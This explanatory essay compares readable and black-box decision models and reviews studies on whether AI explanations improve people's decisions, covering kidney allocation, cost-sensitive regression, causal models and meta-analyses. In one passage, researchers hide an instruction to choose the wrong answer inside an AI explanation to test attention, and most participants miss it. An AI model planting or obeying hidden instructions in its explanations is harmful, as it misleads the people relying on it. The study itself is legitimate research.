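Knowing who benefits from a treatment doesn't show whether doctors will make better decisions with a model. To test that, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly giving some doctors access to the model and comparing outcomes for all patients of doctors with and without it. In the radiotherapy example, 50% of patients would survive six months if their doctors didn't have the model, compared with 40% if their doctors followed it.

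## What is gained and lost by using a model people can read?

An interpretable model lets people see how it produced a risk score or an effect estimate, which makes the result easier to question. It may predict less well than a black box, a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or whose owner keeps the calculation secret.

### Four readable forms

*The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) lists the main kinds of readable model. The table shows how four of them might assess the risk that a bank payment is fraudulent.

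| Form | Example | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Point score | 3 points for a new recipient, 2 for an amount over €1,000 | Add up the points and look up the risk |
| Decision tree | Is the recipient new? If so, is the amount over €1,000? | Answer one question at a time until you reach a group |
| Rule set | If the recipient is new and the amount is over €1,000, the risk is 4% | Find the rules whose conditions all hold |
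| Additive model | A curve for the amount plus a curve for the time of day | Read a value off each curve and add them |

Suppose the bank uses the point score and adds another 2 points for payments made at night. In the past, 4% of payments with 5 points were fraudulent, compared with 0.1% of those with 2 points. A customer's €1,200 payment to a new recipient at noon scores 5 points. Approving it would lose the bank €48 on average, so the bank should block it if blocking costs €10.

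An employee can see that 3 of the 5 points come from the new recipient. She phones the customer and learns that his landlord has changed banks. Without those points the expected loss is €1.20, so she releases the payment. Her manager can also check the rule itself, for example by asking how many past payments the 4% is based on.

People read interpretable models one piece at a time, so Bertsimas and colleagues measure a model's complexity by the number of steps needed to build it, such as the number of terms in a regression or splits in a tree. The price of interpretability is the accuracy lost by limiting the number of steps.

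A model with few steps can still be confusing. In one of their examples, a regression predicts a child's age from height and weight, both measured on standardised scales:

age = 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight

The weight term has a minus sign, even though heavier children are usually older, because height and weight mostly rise together and the weight term corrects the height term. The whole formula has a mean squared error of 0.25. Reading the height term first gives an initial error of 1.13, while reading the weight term first gives 4.74, which is worse than the 2.04 for a model with no terms. Bertsimas and colleagues suggest considering the accuracy of these intermediate steps as well as their number.

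### Rudin's argument and the reply

Rudin and *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) both argue that organisations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. Researchers developed machine learning mainly for low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting and choosing adverts, where a mistake does little harm. When a single mistake can be serious, people need to be able to catch it. It is also unclear whether such decisions ever require a black box, and most developers never try to build a readable model that is equally accurate.

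One of its examples is from the 2018 California wildfires, when Google replaced the Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with a private company's black-box model. People deciding whether it was safe to go outside could not check how the company had calculated the new figure.

The opposing view is that a less accurate model does less good. If a readable model misses a cancer that a black box would have found, the patient gains nothing from the doctor's ability to read the model. *Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) attributes a similar view to the philosopher Alex John London, who argues that accuracy and reliability matter more than explanations in medicine. It also describes a middle position held by Babic and colleagues, who would put accuracy first in diagnosis but might give some of it up when allocating scarce resources, because people who are refused a resource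 are owed a fair procedure.

In *Explainable AI for Enhanced Decision-Making*, an editorial in *Decision Support Systems*, Coussement, Abedin and colleagues (2024) write that business researchers often assume black-box models lead to better decisions. Recent comparisons have strengthened this belief, since XGBoost did well at predicting car insurance claims and financial risk in supply chains. But Coussement and colleagues also warn that the usual statistical measures may not reflect what a business cares about.

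### Equally accurate models

Fazelpour points out that readability doesn't always reduce accuracy. He considers all models whose error is within a small amount, ε, of the best model's error. If at least one of these is readable, an organisation can use it and lose almost no accuracy. There is a real trade-off only if none of them is readable.

This set is often large, partly because records contain overlapping information. If height and weight rise together, models that use either one, or different combinations of the two, can make similar predictions. Limited data also makes models hard to tell apart. In a test on 1,000 cases, an error rate of 18.5% has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so a difference of one point between two models may be due to chance.

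A good readable model may not exist for a particular task. The chances seem better for tables of numbers and categories than for images or text. For example, the four-level tree for German jobseekers performed fairly close to the complex model. A developer can train a black box as a benchmark, then see how close a readable model comes.

Comparisons between readable models and less readable ones should weigh the consequences of decisions, because accuracy counts minor and serious mistakes equally. Fazelpour adds that accuracy is less useful when the model predicts a poor proxy for what people care about, such as health-care costs in place of medical need.

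Fazelpour argues that an organisation should judge the model together with the people who use it. A slightly less accurate model may lead to better decisions if staff understand when to rely on it and can combine it with what they know. Conversely, an update can improve a model's overall accuracy but make it worse on cases where staff had learned to trust it. Simplicity doesn't always help, though. Fazelpour cites research in which people lost trust in predictions when they saw that a simple decision tree had produced them.

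### Which donor kidneys should leave the queue?

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, an October 2026 study by Madeleine Pollack and colleagues, measures what is lost by using a readable model for a high-stakes decision. Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in the United States in 2023 went unused. The organisations that place kidneys offer each one to patients in a fixed order of priority, and the kidney deteriorates while they wait for someone to accept. They can instead place a kidney out of sequence, which is faster but bypasses patients higher on the list.

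The event in this study is early acceptance, meaning that a hospital accepts the kidney for one of the first 100 patients on the list. A kidney that nobody has accepted by then has a 58% chance of being discarded, compared with 20% at the start.

Pollack and colleagues assign a penalty of 1 to leaving a hard-to-place kidney in sequence and 0.5 to needlessly taking an easy-to-place one out, which gives the threshold of 2/3 mentioned earlier. A kidney with a 60% chance of early acceptance should therefore leave the sequence, since the average penalty is 0.40 for keeping it there and 0.30 for taking it out. The researchers chose the 2-to-1 ratio themselves and leave it to future work to ask transplant staff what it should be.

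They used records of 143,821 kidneys from 2016–2019 and from 2023 to mid-2025, and kept 21,574 of them for the final test. These are the results for several models:

| Model | Accuracy | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Donor score, fixed cut-off | 74.4% | 0.245 |
| Donor score, converted to a probability | 73.9% | 0.180 |
| Logistic regression with five predictors | 75.8% | 0.165 |
| Single decision tree | 78.8% | 0.151 |
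| Readable system, with some cases deferred | 80.2% | 0.143 |
| XGBoost | 81.5% | 0.131 |

The donor score in the first two rows is the Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI), which runs from 0% to 100%, with lower scores for better kidneys. Using a fixed KDPI cut-off of 85% is slightly more accurate than converting the score to a probability, but the resulting decisions cost 36% more because nearly all the errors are the costlier kind, leaving hard-to-place kidneys in sequence.

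The accuracy gap between the readable system and XGBoost is about 1.4 points, or roughly 290 extra errors. The total cost would have risen by about 5% if all of these had been lower-cost errors, and by about 10% if all had been higher-cost errors. It actually rose by 9.1%, because about three quarters of the extra errors were higher-cost.

### Acting only when the evidence is clear

The readable system combines two models. One is a decision tree, which puts each kidney in exactly one group. The other is a set of 80 rules taken from a random forest, and several of these rules can apply to the same kidney. The system decides as follows:

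1. Find the tree group and the rules that match the kidney.
2. For each group or rule, count how many matching kidneys in a separate set of past records found a taker early, and calculate a 99% confidence interval for that rate.
3. If several rules match, use the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit. If none match, use 0% to 100%.
4. A model recommends keeping the kidney in sequence if its whole interval is above 2/3, and taking it out if the whole interval is below 2/3. Otherwise it makes no recommendation.
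5. Follow the recommendation if both models agree or if only one makes a recommendation. If they disagree or neither makes one, defer the case.

For *n* past kidneys with an early-acceptance rate of *r*, the limits of the interval are

[*r* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 2.576 for a 99% interval. If 60% of 100 past kidneys found a taker early, the interval runs from 47% to 72%. It includes 2/3, so the model makes no recommendation. If the rate is 60% among 1,000 kidneys, the interval is 56% to 64%, and the model recommends taking the kidney out of sequence.

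Here are four of the profiles in the study, slightly simplified. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly.

| Kidney | Tree | Rule set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDPI above 90.5%, heavy scarring, damaged blood vessels | 3–7% | 2–6% | Both say take it out |
| KDPI up to 41.5%, lower creatinine, little scarring | 92–94% | 89–93% | Both say keep it in |
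| KDPI 27.5–43.5%, raised creatinine, high sodium | 56–79% | 79–88% | Only the rule set decides: keep it in |
| KDPI up to 41.5%, lower creatinine, more scarring | 49–71% | No rule applies | Deferred |

The interval describes the average for a group, so the outcome for any one kidney is still uncertain. Even in a group where 92–94% of kidneys are accepted early, about one in 14 is not.

### Where the extra cost came from

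The two models agreed on 79.4% of the test kidneys, and a single model decided another 14.2%, so readable rules resolved 93.5% of cases. The other 6.5% would go to human reviewers in practice, but in the study XGBoost decided them.

| | Kidneys | XGBoost's average cost | Readable system's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models agree | 17,121 | 0.108 | 0.114 |
| Only the tree decides | 1,689 | 0.224 | 0.287 |
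| Only the rule set decides | 1,371 | 0.222 | 0.267 |
| Deferred to XGBoost | 1,393 | 0.202 | 0.202 |

About two thirds of the readable system's extra cost comes from the kidneys that only one model decided. Most of the hard cases have a KDPI between 60% and 85%. The models agree on about 95% of kidneys above that range, which hospitals rarely accept early, and on about 94% of those with a KDPI of 20% or less.

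Pollack and colleagues also calculated the cost of a stricter system that acts only when both models agree and leaves the rest to XGBoost. Its average cost is only 3.1% above that of XGBoost alone, but readable rules then resolve 79.4% of cases instead of 93.5%. Using readable rules for the additional 14% of kidneys therefore roughly triples the excess cost. That seems a poor bargain to me if the alternative is XGBoost,

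 since the tree's decisions on its 1,689 kidneys were right only 57% of the time. The extra coverage is easier to justify if the alternative is a busy employee with no model at all.

The system also doesn't defer the hardest cases. XGBoost was right about 70% of the deferred kidneys, but only about 65% of those that a single readable model decided. An organisation with limited time for reviews might do better to review the second group first.

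The task may also need fewer than 80 rules. With only seven, the system still resolved 89.2% of cases, at a cost about 8% above XGBoost's. XGBoost's cost was lower partly because it decided more of the cases. A transplant team could read seven rules and a tree in one meeting, but few people could keep 80 overlapping rules in mind.

Because it is less accurate, the readable system would have flagged fewer good-quality discarded kidneys for faster placement than XGBoost. Of the 2,738 discarded kidneys in the test data with a KDPI below 85%, XGBoost would have flagged 2,079 and the readable system 1,920, a difference of 159.

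### Checking the rules against medical research

In return for that loss, people can inspect the reasons behind the decisions. Doctors could review the 113 rules used to make the decisions instead of reviewing 21,574 individual kidneys. This count comes after merging neighbouring tree groups with the same recommendation. Pollack and colleagues tried such a review with an AI agent based on GPT-6 in place of doctors. The agent chose 18 research papers and two official documents, then compared the rules with them. It proposed keeping 62 rules, sending 43 to a doctor and considering the opposite action for eight. If transplant organisations followed this advice, 81% of all test kidneys could still get an automatic decision.

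All eight reversals would keep in sequence kidneys that the rules would take out. Six involve high creatinine, a sign of acute kidney injury. One of these rules covers kidneys with a KDPI of 43.5% or less and very high creatinine, from donors who did not die from lack of oxygen. In the past, only 16–53% of such kidneys were accepted early. The agent cited studies in which transplanted kidneys with this kind of injury lasted about as well as others, so hospitals may have been wrong to refuse them.

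The proposed reversal doesn't follow from that evidence. The model predicts whether hospitals will accept a kidney, not how well it will work. If hospitals keep refusing these kidneys, leaving them in sequence makes good organs more likely to go to waste. A good kidney that most hospitals wrongly refuse is a strong candidate for faster placement. Pollack and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that one such rule would also require hospitals to change their behaviour.

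The audit has other weaknesses. The agent chose its own literature and criteria, and no doctor checked the results. For two rules about scarring, it relied on studies of kidneys with a KDPI above 85%, although the rules apply to much better kidneys. Pollack and colleagues call the audit exploratory.

Even so, the exercise shows why readable rules help. One rule applies only to kidneys recovered up to 2019, so it will never match a new kidney. Others depend on whether the donor was in California. A reviewer can spot these conditions in minutes and ask whether they belong.

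The study can't show how many kidneys the system would save. Pollack and colleagues estimate that it could have flagged about 3,700 of the 8,418 kidneys that went unused in 2023, but a flagged kidney still needs a hospital willing to take it. They excluded donors with a record of out-of-sequence placement, so their data don't show the effect of moving a kidney. The rate of early acceptance fell from 72% in 2016–2019 to 58% in 2023–2025. The test mixed both periods, and the system might do worse on kidneys from future years.

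### Readable corrections for unequal costs

The kidney system makes a yes-or-no decision, but many organisations need to predict an amount, such as a house price or the demand for a product. Predicting too little may cost more than predicting too much. *Interpretable Cost-Sensitive Regression through One-Step Boosting* (Decorte, Raymaekers and Verdonck, 2023) describes a method that trains an ordinary model first and then adds a correction to account for this difference in cost. The correction is a linear formula, so people can read it even if the original model is a black box.

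Suppose each unit of underprediction costs 10 and each unit of overprediction costs 1. As with the shop's stock order, the prediction with the lowest expected cost is then the amount that the true value has a 91% chance of staying below. This is well above the average, so it shouldn't be read as a best guess.

Decorte and colleagues applied this to house prices in King County, Washington. The correction starts from a large constant and varies with the features of the house. Each additional floor lowers the corrected price by about 5%, and each point for condition lowers it by about 3%. They repeated the calculation on 100 random resamples of the data to see which terms were reliable, and found that the terms for a waterfront location and the age of the house could easily be zero.

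The next table compares this method with two others, using the same 10-to-1 costs. One adds the same constant to every prediction, and the other trains the model directly on the costs. The units differ between datasets, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Average cost | No correction | Constant | Linear formula | Direct training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King County houses | 12.25 | 5.03 | 5.19 | 5.09 |
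| Second housing dataset | 13.33 | 6.71 | 5.08 | 8.96 |
| Abalone (a shellfish) | 7.41 | 3.70 | 3.14 | 4.13 |

Most of the saving comes from the constant. In King County, the linear formula did slightly worse than the constant alone, so its terms for floors and condition provided an explanation but did not reduce the cost. On the other two datasets, the formula lowered the cost by a further 15–24%. The results for direct training may be too pessimistic, because Decorte and colleagues tried only a limited range of settings.

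If the original model is also a linear regression, adding the correction produces another linear regression, which people can read in full. With a black box, they can see how the costs changed a prediction but not how the model reached the original prediction. *Diverse ensemble cost-sensitive logistic regression* (2025) avoids this problem for yes-or-no decisions such as fraud detection by combining several cost-sensitive models into a single logistic regression with few terms.

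Training a model on costs can also make it harder to explain. In credit scoring, *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring* (2025) found that training on the cost of each loan saved money but made the explanations significantly less stable, especially when one outcome was much rarer than the other. This is another reason to try an ordinary readable model with a cost-based threshold first.

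### A clear formula with the wrong cause

A manager who reads a model may treat its terms as advice. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models for Decision Support* (Zapata Gonzalez, 2026) shows how this can go wrong in a simulated factory. Larger batches need more workers and use more energy, but the number of workers does not itself affect energy use. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, found one that predicted energy use from productivity and the number of workers. A manager could read it easily and conclude, wrongly, that cutting staff would save energy.

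Zapata Gonzalez's solution starts with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. He fits a separate readable model for each variable that has causes in the graph, using only its direct causes as inputs. To estimate what would happen if every batch had 300 units, he sets the batch size to 300, predicts the variables that depend on it, and uses those predictions to calculate energy use.

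The table shows total error as a percentage of total energy use. The what-if test involved changing the batch size and comparing each model's prediction with the simulation's true result.

| | Ordinary prediction | What-if test |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic regression, all variables | 0.7% | 42.4% |
| Symbolic regression, causal graph | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Additive model, all variables | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| Additive model, causal graph | 0.1% | 0.4% |
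| XGBoost, all variables | 3.4% | 11.5% |
| XGBoost, causal graph | 3.6% | 0.7% |

The usual test on new data would not have revealed the problem, because the number of workers predicts energy use well as long as nobody changes how the factory runs. Black-box models had the same weakness, so the causal graph made more difference than readability did. The readable models had an advantage here because the simulation used fairly simple formulas.

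The results were much less impressive on four benchmark datasets. The causal models again did better than the others in the what-if tests, but their errors were still slightly larger in total than the values to be predicted, which is too inaccurate to guide most decisions. The readable causal additive model was almost as accurate as the best black box in this comparison, with an error of 104.7% compared with 104.1%.

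Zapata Gonzalez gave the causal models the correct graph in every test. A real factory would have to draw its own graph from expert knowledge and data, and a missing or reversed arrow could produce a wrong formula that is just as easy to read. He didn't test whether managers could understand the formulas and curves or make better decisions with them.

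## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

Many organisations use black-box models and give staff a post-hoc explanation with each prediction. Researchers often judge these explanations by how closely they match the model's workings, or by whether users say they understand them. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) instead measures how much explanations improve people's decisions.

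### Three ways to value an explanation

Their method needs a score for each combination of action and outcome. In their example, a doctor decides whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Not doing a biopsy scores ε, a number between 0 and 1, in both cases, because nobody finds out whether the patient has the disease. For a patient with risk *p*, a biopsy scores *p* on average, so the doctor should do one when *p* is above the threshold ε.

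Guo and colleagues compare real people with an ideal reasoner, who knows how often each outcome follows each pattern of data and always picks the action with the highest expected score. If *V* is the information available, *a* the action and *s* the outcome, the ideal reasoner's average score is

*R*(*V*) = average over *V* of [max over *a* of E(score of *a* and *s* | *V*)]

They then define three values:

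- The best-case value is *R*(data) − *R*(base rate only). No aid to using the data can add more than this to the score of someone who starts from the base rate.
- The complementary value is *R*(data) − *R*(people's unaided decisions). This is the part of the best-case value that people don't already capture.
- The behavioural value is people's average score with the explanation minus their average score without it. Measuring it takes an experiment.

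An invented example shows how they differ. Suppose 100 patients each have a 70% risk, another 100 each have a 10% risk, and ε is 0.5. Doctors biopsy 80 of the high-risk patients and 20 of the others without an explanation, and 90 and 10 with one.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ideal reasoner, base rate only (no biopsies) | 0.50 |
| Doctors without the explanation | 0.54 |
| Doctors with the explanation | 0.57 |
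| Ideal reasoner with the patients' data | 0.60 |

The best-case value is 0.10, the complementary value is 0.06 and the behavioural value is 0.03. With the explanation, the doctors therefore gained half of the improvement still available to them (0.03 of 0.06). If the best-case value had been close to zero, the hospital could have skipped the experiment and looked for a different problem.

Guo and colleagues also estimated these values from hospital records and chest X-rays, with ε again at 0.5. The best-case value was about 0.12, or roughly a quarter of the score from knowing only the base rate. They compared four kinds of explanation. Two were the popular methods LIME and SHAP, which score how much each input contributed to a prediction. The other two showed the most similar patient with the same prediction, or the most similar one with a different prediction. The similar patients carried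 more information about the disease than the LIME and SHAP scores, but all four kinds of explanation carried much less than the patient's own data.

This was only a demonstration, and no doctor saw any of the explanations. The "disease" was a heart problem inferred from blood tests, and the "doctors' decisions" came from rules applied to radiology reports.

### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

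Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from the inputs and the prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both. They use a theorem by Blackwell on comparing sources of information, but the idea takes only three steps:

1. The explanation *z* is a fixed function of the inputs *x* and the prediction *ŷ*. Anyone who has *x* and *ŷ* could in principle work out *z*.
2. Learning *z* therefore doesn't change the probability of the outcome: P(*s* | *x*, *ŷ*, *z*) = P(*s* | *x*, *ŷ*).
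3. With the same probabilities, the same action is best, so the average score stays the same.

For example, a bank's software might flag a payment with the explanation that the recipient is new. An ideal reasoner with the payment record would already know this and how much it matters.

The same argument applies to the prediction, which is also a function of the inputs, so the proof gives no reason to show people predictions without explanations. It implies that when people have all the inputs, a prediction or an explanation can help only by making up for people's limitations. A developer should therefore be able to say which limitation an explanation addresses.

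Guo and colleagues describe how explanations might help some people make better decisions. Some people miss or misread part of the data, and an explanation might direct their attention to it, for example by highlighting a patch on an X-ray for a tired radiologist. Others judge the risk correctly but choose inconsistently, and an explanation might help them recognise when to follow the model. People who know nothing about how the data relate to the outcome can't judge whether an explanation makes sense, so they need direct information, such as how likely the prediction is to be right.

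The proof also assumes that the person has all of the model's inputs. If an ideal reasoner sees only the prediction, an explanation can inform them. A doctor may also have information that isn't in the model's inputs, such as how the patient looks. Guo and colleagues check for this by testing whether the ideal reasoner does better with the inputs and the doctors' decisions than with the inputs alone.

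### Fake hotel reviews and beer reviews

Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments on AI assistance. In one, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. In the other, by Bansal and colleagues, they judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy, percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
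| Hotel reviews | Important words highlighted | +10 (7 to 13) |
| | Two similar reviews | +8 (4 to 11) |
| | Random words highlighted | +7 (3 to 10) |
| Book reviews | Reasons for the model's answer | +1 (0 to 2) |
| | Reasons for both answers | 0 (−1 to 1) |
| | Reasons written by experts | 0 (−1 to 1) |
| Beer reviews | Reasons for the model's answer | −1 (−2 to 0) |
| | Reasons for both answers | −2 (−3 to −1) |
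| | Reasons written by experts | 0 (−1 to 1) |

A further version, which switched between giving reasons for one answer and for both, also changed accuracy by only a point in either direction.

In the hotel task, people's unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the best-case value, which was roughly 50 percentage points based on the reported figures. That left about 40 points to gain, and highlighting the important words achieved a quarter of that gain. In the book and beer tasks, the explanations contained almost nothing useful that wasn't already reflected in people's own decisions. Guo and colleagues argue that the researchers could have discovered this beforehand by testing a few people without explanations.

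The effect of the random highlighting is harder to explain. It gave no information about which words mattered, yet it raised accuracy almost as much as the real highlighting. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from something other than the model's reasons, perhaps from making people read more carefully. Guo and colleagues also developed their method after both experiments were published, so it has not yet predicted the result of a new one.

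### What the meta-analyses found

Explanations did not significantly improve decisions in a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. The meta-analysis covered 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers, not "370 studies" as Guo and colleagues write. An effect size is a difference in performance measured in standard deviations, and an experiment with several conditions can contribute more than one.

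On average, people with AI help scored 0.64 standard deviations above people working alone, but 0.23 below the better of the person alone and the AI alone. Neither result depended significantly on whether the AI gave an explanation. This finding about explanations is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison, because the experiments with and without explanations also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems.

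A later update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), found a more favourable pattern. It used AI agents to search for experiments with generative AI and extract the results, which produced 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and this gain was larger when the AI gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

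The result on explanations may reflect a real improvement, since people can learn relevant facts from a language model. But Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory. They tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and these features often occurred together. Experiments that randomly assign the explanation provide clearer evidence.

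### More reliance, but no more accuracy

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, ran such an experiment with 320 people online. Half the participants predicted whether a student would pass a class, and the other half predicted whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw predictions from OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which were right about 70% of the time. A quarter of each group saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation the model had written in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After six practice cases, each person judged 20 more and learned after each one whether they had been right.

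Explanations made no significant difference to accuracy (*p* = 0.44), but people followed the model significantly more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. Mildly persuasive explanations had a similar but less certain effect. Reliance levelled off with the extremely persuasive version, although the researchers had expected it to keep rising with persuasiveness. The exaggerated language may have put people off.

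Following a model more often should raise people's accuracy if the model is usually right, unless they mainly follow it more when it is wrong. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and people become 5 percentage points more likely to follow it, whether it is right or wrong. They gain 0.70 × 5 = 3.5 points from right predictions and lose 0.30 × 5 = 1.5 points from wrong ones, so their accuracy rises by 2 points. Accuracy would stay the same only if reliance rose 70/30, or about 2.3 times, as much on wrong predictions as on right ones.

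The data seem to fit this pattern. In an exploratory analysis, reliance rose on both correct and wrong predictions, but mostly on the wrong ones. Marusich and colleagues also found that about 23% of people who saw persuasive explanations did better than the model, compared with about 31% of those who saw neutral explanations or none, though that difference could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the researchers found that newer models wrote broadly similar explanations when given the same prompts.

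*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports an online study in which 283 people predicted whether university students would drop out. For each of 15 students, participants made a first prediction, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final prediction. Some participants saw no explanation, while others saw which facts had most influenced the AI's suggestion, shown as highlighting in the data table, a bar chart or text.

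When the AI disagreed with them, people changed their minds 43% of the time. The odds of switching were 6.5 times as high with text as with no explanation, and 4.9 times as high with a bar chart, though both estimates are very uncertain. Highlighting had no clear effect, even though it contained the same information. The format therefore seems to have influenced people at least as much as the content.

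People followed good advice somewhat more often than bad. They switched to the AI's answer in 48% of cases when the AI was right and they were wrong, and in 34% when they were right and the AI was wrong. But the text explanations convinced participants with no experience of AI without helping them tell good advice from bad. After reading the explanations, these participants switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong.

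Many participants barely looked at the explanations, spending less than five seconds on them in 45% of cases. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those who had passed an ordinary attention test missed it. They may have seen no reason to read closely, because in that case the AI agreed with their first choice. With the AI's help, participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, but they would have reached 73% by following every suggestion it made.

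### Nurse schedules

Online participants have little at stake. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations with 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom planned shifts as part of their job. Software suggested changes to a month's schedule, such as giving a nurse a day off when a shift had too many staff. Each participant judged six suggestions with a short explanation, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without, in random order.

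| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence in the decision, out of 7 | 5.69 | 5.75 |
| Share of viewing time on the suggestions (median) | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Share of viewing time on the schedule (median) | 71.2% | 63.5% |

In interviews, 11 participants called the explanations meaningful and useful, and several said the explanations made them more willing to follow the advice. Yet the number of suggestions accepted was almost exactly the same with and without explanations. A study this small could miss a moderate difference. It also did not measure which suggestions were good, so people might have accepted better ones without accepting more.

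The last two rows come from eye-tracking glasses. With explanations, people spent more of their time looking at the suggestions and less looking at the schedule they were about to change. Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that the explanations reassured people and partly replaced their own checking. The explanations may instead have given people the information they would have looked for in the schedule, which would save time without doing harm. To tell these possibilities apart, the researchers could include some bad suggestions and see whether staff catch fewer of them when an explanation is present.

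### Were these fair tests?

Defenders of explanations can reply that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. Only ten included conditions in which participants were told the correct answer after each case. The typical study had no practice cases and 30 test cases in a single session.

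Berger and colleagues compared the performance of a person working with an AI to that of whichever was better alone. With explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations (148 effect sizes). With both explanations and feedback, it did better by 0.30, but this estimate is based on only 24 effect sizes, and its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. No study randomly varied whether people got feedback, so something else about those experiments may explain the difference.

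In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, participants got feedback on all 26 cases, and the explanations still didn't make them more accurate. They may have needed more practice, but adding a few rounds of feedback isn't enough. Feedback is also slower in many real jobs. A bank may wait months to learn whether a borrower defaults, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

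The choice of task matters too, but it creates a dilemma. Explanations have the most to add where people do badly on their own, and those people may also be the worst at judging an explanation. The 2024 meta-analysis describes an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same set-up for different tasks, in which people sometimes also saw how accurate the AI was on similar cases:

| | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
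|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. For a task like the hotel reviews, an organisation might do better to let the model decide and use its staff elsewhere, if it can check the model's accuracy and people can appeal.

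### Explanations for auditors and applicants

Experiments on single decisions also miss other uses of explanations. An auditor who finds a faulty rule can improve every later decision, even if no user reads an explanation. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Koh and Liang, who traced a model's predictions back to the training examples that most influenced them. This helped them find mislabelled examples and make the model more accurate.

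People affected by a decision may also need explanations. Suppose a bank refuses a loan because its records show three missed payments, and the applicant knows that two of them belong to someone else with the same name. Guo and colleagues' proof doesn't apply here, because the applicant can't see the bank's inputs. The explanation gives her new information, and she can then tell the bank about the error. Some laws support this kind of challenge. Orgad and colleagues point to the European Union's AI Act, which has explanation requirements for high-risk systems, and to the EU's data protection law, which gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions.

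Explanations can also show applicants what to change, such as their income, to get a different result. This advice can mislead them because changing a number the model uses may not change the real risk. The factory formula in the previous section could mislead a manager for the same reason.

These uses need testing as much as the others, but with different measures of success. For an audit, the measure could be the share of planted faults that auditors find, and for appeals, the share of wrong refusals that the bank corrects. Guo and colleagues tried a small audit of this kind. They trained one language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones. The auditor then had to work out which model had produced a piece of text, using descriptions of up to five patterns active inside the model.

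In a study by Guo and colleagues, three patterns contained nearly all the information needed for the task but raised the auditor's accuracy by only 2 percentage points. Five patterns raised it by 4. The auditor was another language model, so the result may not hold for people, but it does show that a reader can miss the answer even when an explanation contains it.

Orgad and colleagues want researchers to judge all work on interpretability partly by the actions it makes possible. They focus on neural networks and define an action as a decision that someone would not otherwise have made. By that definition alone, the neutral explanations in Marusich and colleagues' experiment succeeded, because they led people to follow the model more often. Orgad and colleagues therefore also ask for evidence that the action did some good. For decision-support tools, they suggest checking whether people perform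 better, whether the intended users understand the explanation, and whether the explanation stays stable when the case changes slightly.

They also recommend comparing methods with simpler ways of getting the same result. In one benchmark they cite, prompts or further training often steered a language model's behaviour better than interpretability methods did. A hospital could compare an explanation of a model's prediction with a single sentence about how often the model is right for similar patients.

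One objection is that nobody can predict which discoveries will be useful, so researchers should follow their curiosity. Orgad and colleagues accept this for exploratory research, but it is a poor reason for a hospital to show its staff an untested explanation.

### Showing the consequences instead

Most explanations describe how a model reached its prediction, but staff also need to know what is likely to happen if they act on it. Guo and colleagues assume that the ideal reasoner already knows the score for every outcome. Real people may not, so showing them the consequences could help in a way that explaining the prediction can't.

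*Cost-Aware Prediction (CAP)* (Yu, Dippel and colleagues, 2025) presents a system meant to help doctors choose between home care and the usual return to hospital when a patient with heart failure gets worse. An XGBoost model predicts whether the patient will die within a year, and patients at high risk get home care. The data cover 30,021 patients in western Sweden, 22% of whom died within a year of leaving hospital. The model has an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.79 for logistic regression.

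The system adds a chart and four written summaries to the prediction. The chart shows the total cost at every decision threshold and divides it into costs to patients' quality of life and costs to the health service. A decision curve instead combines everything into one number. Clinicians in the project agreed on the costs, which Yu and colleagues present as an example. In this table, each figure is the cost of the treatment plus that of any error, and negative numbers are benefits.

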